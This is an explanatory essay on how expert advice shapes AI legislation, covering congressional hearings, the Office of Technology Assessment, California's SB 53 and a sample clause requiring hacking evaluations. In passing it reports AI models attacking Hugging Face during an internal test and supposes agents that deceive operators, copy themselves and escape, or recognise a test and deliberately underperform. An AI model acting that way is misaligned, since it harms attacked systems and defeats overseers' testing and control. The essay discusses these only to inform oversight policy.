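At a hearing, a witness typically submits a written statement, speaks for about five minutes and answers questions. Members can send further questions afterwards. The written answers are often more useful for drafting, because staff can ask for the detail they lack and the witness has time to consult colleagues and check figures.

Private briefings let legislators admit what they don't understand. Senator Sanders planned one for senators of both parties on 16 September 2026, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026). It was to include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. But other experts don't hear what is said in a private briefing, so they can't correct any mistakes.

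Since 1973 the American Association for the Advancement of Science has run a fellowship programme that places scientists in congressional offices, usually for a year. Unlike a witness who leaves after testifying, a fellow can follow a clause from draft to draft and object when a change makes no technical sense.

Outside groups can also write the whole bill, and ready-made text can become law whatever its quality. In 2019, USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity found that over eight years state legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation, and that more than 2,100 had become law. Many of the bills came from industry groups.

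### Congress's own advisers

Congress employs experts of its own. Analysts at the Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, answer members' questions in confidence and explain existing law, but don't recommend policies. The Government Accountability Office audits agencies and also assesses new technologies, including AI. In 2019 it set up a larger science and technology team for these assessments.

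From 1972 to 1995 Congress also had an Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), with a board drawn equally from both parties. It produced about 750 studies, which typically set out several policy options and their likely effects without choosing one. In 1983, for example, it reviewed the research on lie detectors and found little evidence that they worked for screening employees. Five years later Congress banned most private employers from using them. The study helped because the law depended on whether the machine could do what its sellers claimed. Legislators have much the same question about tests of AI models.

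In 1995, a new Republican majority stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which cost about $22 million a year, to save money. Congress never repealed the law that created it, so an appropriation could bring it back. But some members had complained that its reports came too late, and a full study could take 18 months or more. If METR's faster trend held, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow 32-fold during such a study. A revived OTA would need to publish short updates as well as long reports.

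### What studies of Congress have found

Carol Weiss, a Harvard sociologist, interviewed committee staff in the 1980s and found that they often used research to support positions they already held. Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You later compiled records of more than 750,000 witnesses at about 74,000 hearings between 1960 and 2018, and found that partisan considerations affected whom committees invited. In a 2025 study of policy documents, Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang found that committees under Democratic control were about 1.8 times as likely to cite research as those under Republican control.

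In a more encouraging experiment, Max Crowley and colleagues worked with 96 congressional offices and put a randomly chosen group in touch with researchers on child and family policy. Compared with the other offices, this group came to value research more for understanding issues and used more of it in the bills they introduced. Because the group was chosen at random, the contact with researchers probably caused the difference. However, the study didn't test whether the bills were better, and child policy has a much longer research record than frontier AI.

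### Three hearings on AI

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. When Senator John Kennedy pressed the witnesses for specific rules, Altman proposed three: a new agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities, safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, and independent audits. He gave one example of a test, which was whether a model could copy itself and escape. He did not specify the scale at which a license would be required, the result needed to pass the tests, or the penalty for breaking the rules.

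That September the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework that included a licensing body. By the time they introduced S. 2938 two years later, licensing had become one option for a future plan. Altman had changed his position too, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. His original proposal could go no further until someone settled the details, and the senators then had to do that without its best-known supporter.

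In September 2024 the same subcommittee heard from former insiders, including Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee. Both wanted protection for employees who report dangers. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Their testimony contributed to the bill, as did OpenAI employees' complaints about restrictive contracts. The request was easy to draft because Congress had already protected whistleblowers in aviation and at listed companies and could reuse that wording. There is no comparable statute to copy for dangerous-capability tests.

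The third hearing took place on 30 September 2026, after the summer's attacks. LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that a Homeland Security subcommittee questioned researchers and lawyers about which policies to pursue. But its chairman, Hawley, had already chosen one, and he used the hearing to promote a forthcoming bill that would make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A witness who wants to influence a bill at this stage does better to discuss its terms than to argue for regulation in general. For example, Hawley's drafters would need to know how investigators can tell an agent that attacked on its own from one that followed a customer's instructions.

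### From the California report to SB 53

The clearest case of expert advice becoming AI law is in California. After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Newsom asked three academic leaders to write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. On 9 July, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments to SB 53 based on their recommendations, according to Encode AI (2025), a co-sponsor of the bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

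The experts had not drafted any clauses and wrote that they were arguing neither for nor against any bill. The table, which draws largely on the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), shows how their advice entered the law.

| What the experts advised | What SB 53 does | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond that of older tools such as search engines | Ignores information that the public can get in similar form elsewhere | |
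| Make developers publish more about safety, security, testing, training data and how people use their models | Requires a published framework and a report on each new model | Training data and use |
| Encourage outside evaluation and protect the researchers who do it | Makes large developers describe how they use outside evaluators | Audits from 2030, and legal protection for researchers |
| Consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangers as well as crimes | Protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger | Contractors |
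| Require incident reports from developers and accept them from users | Does both | Any power for officials to widen the definition of an incident |
| Provide a way to update thresholds and to replace the measures they use | Has a state department recommend changes every year | The Attorney General's power to make the changes |

Of the experts' concepts, marginal risk translated best into legislative text. Experts used it to ask whether a model adds to dangers that society already accepts, and drafters turned that question into an exclusion that a court can apply by comparing the model's answer with what was already public. This was possible because the experts had explained the concept well enough for a drafter to find an observable test for it.

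The advice on incident reporting was followed less well. The experts recommended starting with a narrow set of harms, so that officials wouldn't get more reports than they could handle, then reviewing the results often and perhaps letting an agency widen the criteria. Legislators adopted the narrow definition but no way to widen it, and it didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, at least as state officials read it. When advice has several linked parts, legislators can adopt only the easiest one. The experts could have reduced this risk by writing that they recommended a narrow definition only if someone had the power to expand it.

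The report also left most of the numbers to politicians, including the 50 casualties, the 15 days and the $1 million fine. Legislators raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, not because of new evidence about which companies were dangerous.

The report's influence on the new bill is debatable. SB 1047 had already contained whistleblower protections, safety protocols and a public computing cluster, so Wiener had plenty of text to work from when the report came out. The experts' main contribution may have been to give him and Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, something to agree on. In a statement published by the California Governor's Office (2025), Wiener thanked Newsom for convening the experts and working with him to refine the new bill. According to a CalMatters hearing transcript, Encode's Adam Billen told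 legislators that the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's staff and others, and brought the bill closer to the report's recommendations.

Experts' views also appear in the bill's findings, the opening statements that explain why a legislature is acting. *California SB 53* (2025) cites both the report and testimony from hearings. But findings don't impose duties, and a witness's argument can appear in them without affecting the clauses that follow. The House's drafting lawyers consider findings generally unnecessary, and ask members who want some to send in their own draft.

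### How much different kinds of advice settle

On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders about AI legislation. In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, they asked for binding standards set by the government rather than companies, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They did not name an agency, a threshold, a penalty or a date. A senator could use the letter to reject a draft bill, such as one that blocks stronger state laws, but could not write a bill from it. Leaving out such details can also help a coalition agree. Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies both signed, and might not have agreed on an agency.

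Senator Cantwell's six principles are at a similar stage, with no legislative text yet. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide said that enforcement would be worked out "as we turn this into a bill". The aide was more specific about testing, suggesting that national security experts might test whether AI systems help with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside evaluators might test whether agents deceive their operators or escape. This is useful detail about who would do the testing, and it seems to reflect technical advice.

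Policy blueprints settle more of a bill's details than testimony does, but they can still leave gaps. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviews the blueprint OpenAI published in June 2026, provision by provision. The blueprint calls for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to evaluate frontier models before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The term "severe risk" determines what companies must evaluate, which whistleblowers the law protects and who is liable for harm, yet the blueprint never defines it. Khan notes that a drafter would also need to specify what the published safety reports must contain, how often and where to file them, and who settles disputes over redactions.

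ARI's own blueprint includes more figures. It would cover developers that have trained a model with 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. An emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the whole law would expire after nine years. ARI leaves open which agency would do the work and how large the fines would be.

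Ball's 2025 draft statute is written as a bill. It provides for enforcement in one sentence, which makes a breach an unfair or deceptive practice under the Federal Trade Commission Act and so brings in an existing agency, its procedures and its penalties.

| | Who is covered | Who enforces | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition letter | Developers of "advanced AI" | The government | Not specified |
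| OpenAI's blueprint | Frontier developers, with no threshold given | CAISI evaluates, outside auditors check compliance | Liability in principle, but no power to block a release |
| ARI's blueprint | 10^26 operations and $100 million a year on training | A regulator, not yet chosen | Fines of unspecified size, and emergency orders |
| Ball's draft statute | $1 billion on AI research over 36 months | Federal Trade Commission | The commission's existing penalties and court orders |

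Finished text can influence a bill in ways that are hard to see. The FRONTIER Act's middle tier also depends on spending $1 billion over 36 months, and its block on state laws shares the phrase "new substantive obligations" with Ball's draft. This doesn't prove copying, since both texts may have drawn on a third. But Ball's block ended after three years, so a dispute over what counted as "new" would have mattered less than it does under a permanent block. Cavello and colleagues warn that drafters who reuse a definition can lose the terms that limited its scope, and the same can happen with other clauses.

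Ball's draft also shows how professional drafters can help. It says that "dangerous capability" *means* a capability "such as" those on a list, so a court couldn't tell whether the list is complete. Two of its definitions are numbered 14. A legislative lawyer would fix both problems in minutes, though fixing the first requires somebody to decide what the list should cover.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, included more technical detail in its 2024 model bill. One critic complained that the bill read like an agency regulation, and that a statute should use broad terms and leave figures such as 10^26 to officials. The group answered that the bill expressly let the administrator change the technical thresholds. That is a good answer, especially since *Loper Bright*, because courts will still respect a clearly granted power to amend a number. The figure also gives companies a definite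 threshold to follow until the agency acts. The critic was right, though, that a legislator has to be able to defend such a figure in debate, which is easier if the experts who proposed it have explained where it came from.

### Turning a recommendation into a clause

If a legislator is most worried about hacking, for example, the recommendation that "developers should test for dangerous capabilities" needs seven additions before it can be used to draft a bill.

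**The actor.** "Developers" becomes "a large frontier developer", which the bill defines elsewhere by training compute and spending.

A test required only before release would come too late to prevent an incident like the one in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The clause therefore also covers internal use beyond 14 days, which gives the company time to run the required test.

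To define the act, an engineer would want the model's misuse filters turned off, as in OpenAI's test, and the best available tools and prompts used. The clause should cover public methods as well as those "known to the developer", because otherwise a company would benefit from not looking for better ones. After July's attack, the engineer would also insist on computers with no route to the internet.

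As evidence, the developer has to file a record that lets someone else repeat the test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that US courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure requirement if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". The clause therefore requires methods and results, not the company's opinion on whether its model is safe.

The director of a federal testing centre can check the result by repeating the test within 30 days. After that, the developer may release the model even if the director hasn't finished, which is the weakness Khan found in OpenAI's blueprint. The bill could instead make the developer wait, but an understaffed office could then block releases indefinitely.

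**The consequence.** A model that scores above a set level needs specified safeguards, and a company that breaks the rules pays a fine.

The director reviews the test every six months because it will go out of date, and the section expires after five years.

In the resulting text, bold marks words that rest mainly on science and italics mark political choices. The remaining words give the provision legal effect, and the figures are only examples.

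> (a) A *large frontier developer* may not *deploy a frontier model, or use it internally for more than 14 days*, unless the developer has completed the hacking evaluation and filed a record of it with the Director.
>
> (b) The developer shall conduct the evaluation **with the model's misuse filters off**, **with the most effective tools and prompts that are public or known to the developer**, and **on computers with no route to the internet**.
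>
> (c) The record shall state the methods and results **in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat the evaluation**.
>
> (d) The Director may repeat the evaluation. The developer may not deploy the model *until 30 days after filing the record*.
>
> (e) If the model completes more than *20 percent* of the attacks in the evaluation **without human help**, the developer may not deploy it or continue to use it internally without **the safeguards that the Director specifies**.
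>
> (f) A developer that violates this section is liable for a civil penalty of *not more than $5 million for each day of the violation*.
>
> (g) The Director shall by regulation specify the evaluation and the safeguards *not later than 180 days after enactment*, and shall review both *every 6 months*. This section expires *5 years after enactment*.

A legislative lawyer would notice that subsection (a) would ban every new release until the director had specified a test, because a federal bill takes effect on the day of enactment unless it states otherwise. If that isn't the intention, the clause needs a start date. The lawyer would probably not add a line authorising money for the director, because a duty to act already implies permission for Congress to fund it, though Congress would still have to provide the money.

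The 20 percent figure is the hardest, because it depends on both science and politics. Suppose that ten models have taken the test, and that in later trials against realistic, well-defended networks, four proved dangerous and six did not.

| Level in subsection (e) | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 4 of 4 | 5 of 6 |
| 20 percent | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
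| 40 percent | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 |

On these results, a scientist can advise against 10 percent, because 20 percent catches just as many dangerous models and restricts fewer harmless ones. She can't choose between 20 and 40 percent on scientific grounds. The higher level would miss two dangerous models in exchange for sparing two harmless ones, and legislators have to decide whether to accept that trade. She should also warn them that ten models is a very small sample, and that a model which recognised the test and deliberately underperformed would not be caught at any level.

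Advice in this form is much more useful to a drafter than "20 percent" alone or "it depends", and it also shows researchers what to work on next. Nobody has a table like this for hacking. A legislative aide who asked for one would let researchers know which experiment lawmakers need.

### Paid witnesses, errors and hidden value judgements

The people who know most about frontier models usually work for the companies that make them, so excluding industry witnesses would leave legislators badly informed. Witnesses' financial interests are not always visible. House rules require outside witnesses to disclose federal grants and payments from foreign governments related to the hearing, but a professor doesn't have to mention that an AI company funds her laboratory. Advocates of regulation have funders too. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a charity concerned about catastrophic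 risk from AI, was funding fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices. The handbook of AI definitions by Cavello and colleagues discloses support from Fathom, which backs the FRONTIER Act.

A committee can reduce the problem by asking paid witnesses for information that others can check. For example, it can ask a company how many days its last three evaluations took and how many staff they needed. Those figures are much easier to verify than the company's claim that a testing rule would slow innovation.

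Experts with no financial stake also disagree. The California report acknowledges that experts differ on how likely severe harm from AI is. Fei-Fei Li, one of the report's leaders, had publicly opposed SB 1047, while Yoshua Bengio, who reviewed the draft, had supported it. Both could still contribute to the report because it focused on disclosure and reporting, which make sense to people with different estimates of the risk. The same method would not have produced a pass mark for a test. When a committee needs one, it learns more by asking opposing experts what test result would change their minds than by asking each for a probability of disaster.

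Numbers can also give a false impression of precision, or be wrong. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in the same analysis of SB 53, describes SB 1047's threshold as 10^26 operations "per second", but the threshold is a total. A cluster of a million chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, performs 10^21 a second, which is 100,000 times too slow to meet the threshold the committee described. An engineer would have caught the mistake on a first reading. It did no harm because the bill had the right unit, but in a statute the words "per second" would have exempted every developer in the world.

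It is harder to catch a value judgement that an expert presents as a finding. "This model is safe to release" combines an estimate of the risk with a view about how much risk the public should accept, even though it sounds like a test result. The coalition's letter to the Senate states that advanced AI presents "substantial" catastrophic risks, and readers who agree about the probability may still disagree about whether to call it substantial. A staff member can separate the estimate from the judgement by asking the expert what she measured, and then what level of risk she would accept and why. Her answer to the second question may be wise, but she has no more authority on it than the voters who elected the committee's members.

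### Should experts leave the drafting to others?

Some people think experts should only explain the evidence. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke distinguished experts who argue for one policy from those who, like OTA, clarify or widen the range of choices. An expert who brings a finished bill has made choices that belong to elected politicians, including how large the fines should be and who pays for the tests. The expert may also know little about the existing law that the bill would have to fit. Khan similarly argues that if legislators merely approve what a developer has written, the result doesn't meet the spirit of a democratic process.

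The objection is strong against experts who draft a whole statute alone. But if independent experts avoid drafting altogether, legislators will still receive drafts from companies and campaign groups. Specific clauses are also easier to criticise than general principles. Ball's draft uses specific wording, so readers can find mistakes such as its numbering error, which is harder to do with the general principles in the coalition's letter.

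California's experience suggests a division of labour. The experts supplied concepts and reasons, and Wiener's office, the sponsors and the governor's staff turned them into law. That worked well for most of the bill, but the final wording lacked a technical check. Amendments to SB 53 went into print late in the week before its committee hearing on 11 September 2025, and the committee noted that some advocates might not have had time to respond to them. In an afternoon, a safety researcher could have tested the definition of a critical safety incident against half a dozen plausible escape scenarios and found that most were not reportable. Legislators might have kept the definition anyway to get the bill passed, but they would have known which incidents would not have to be reported.
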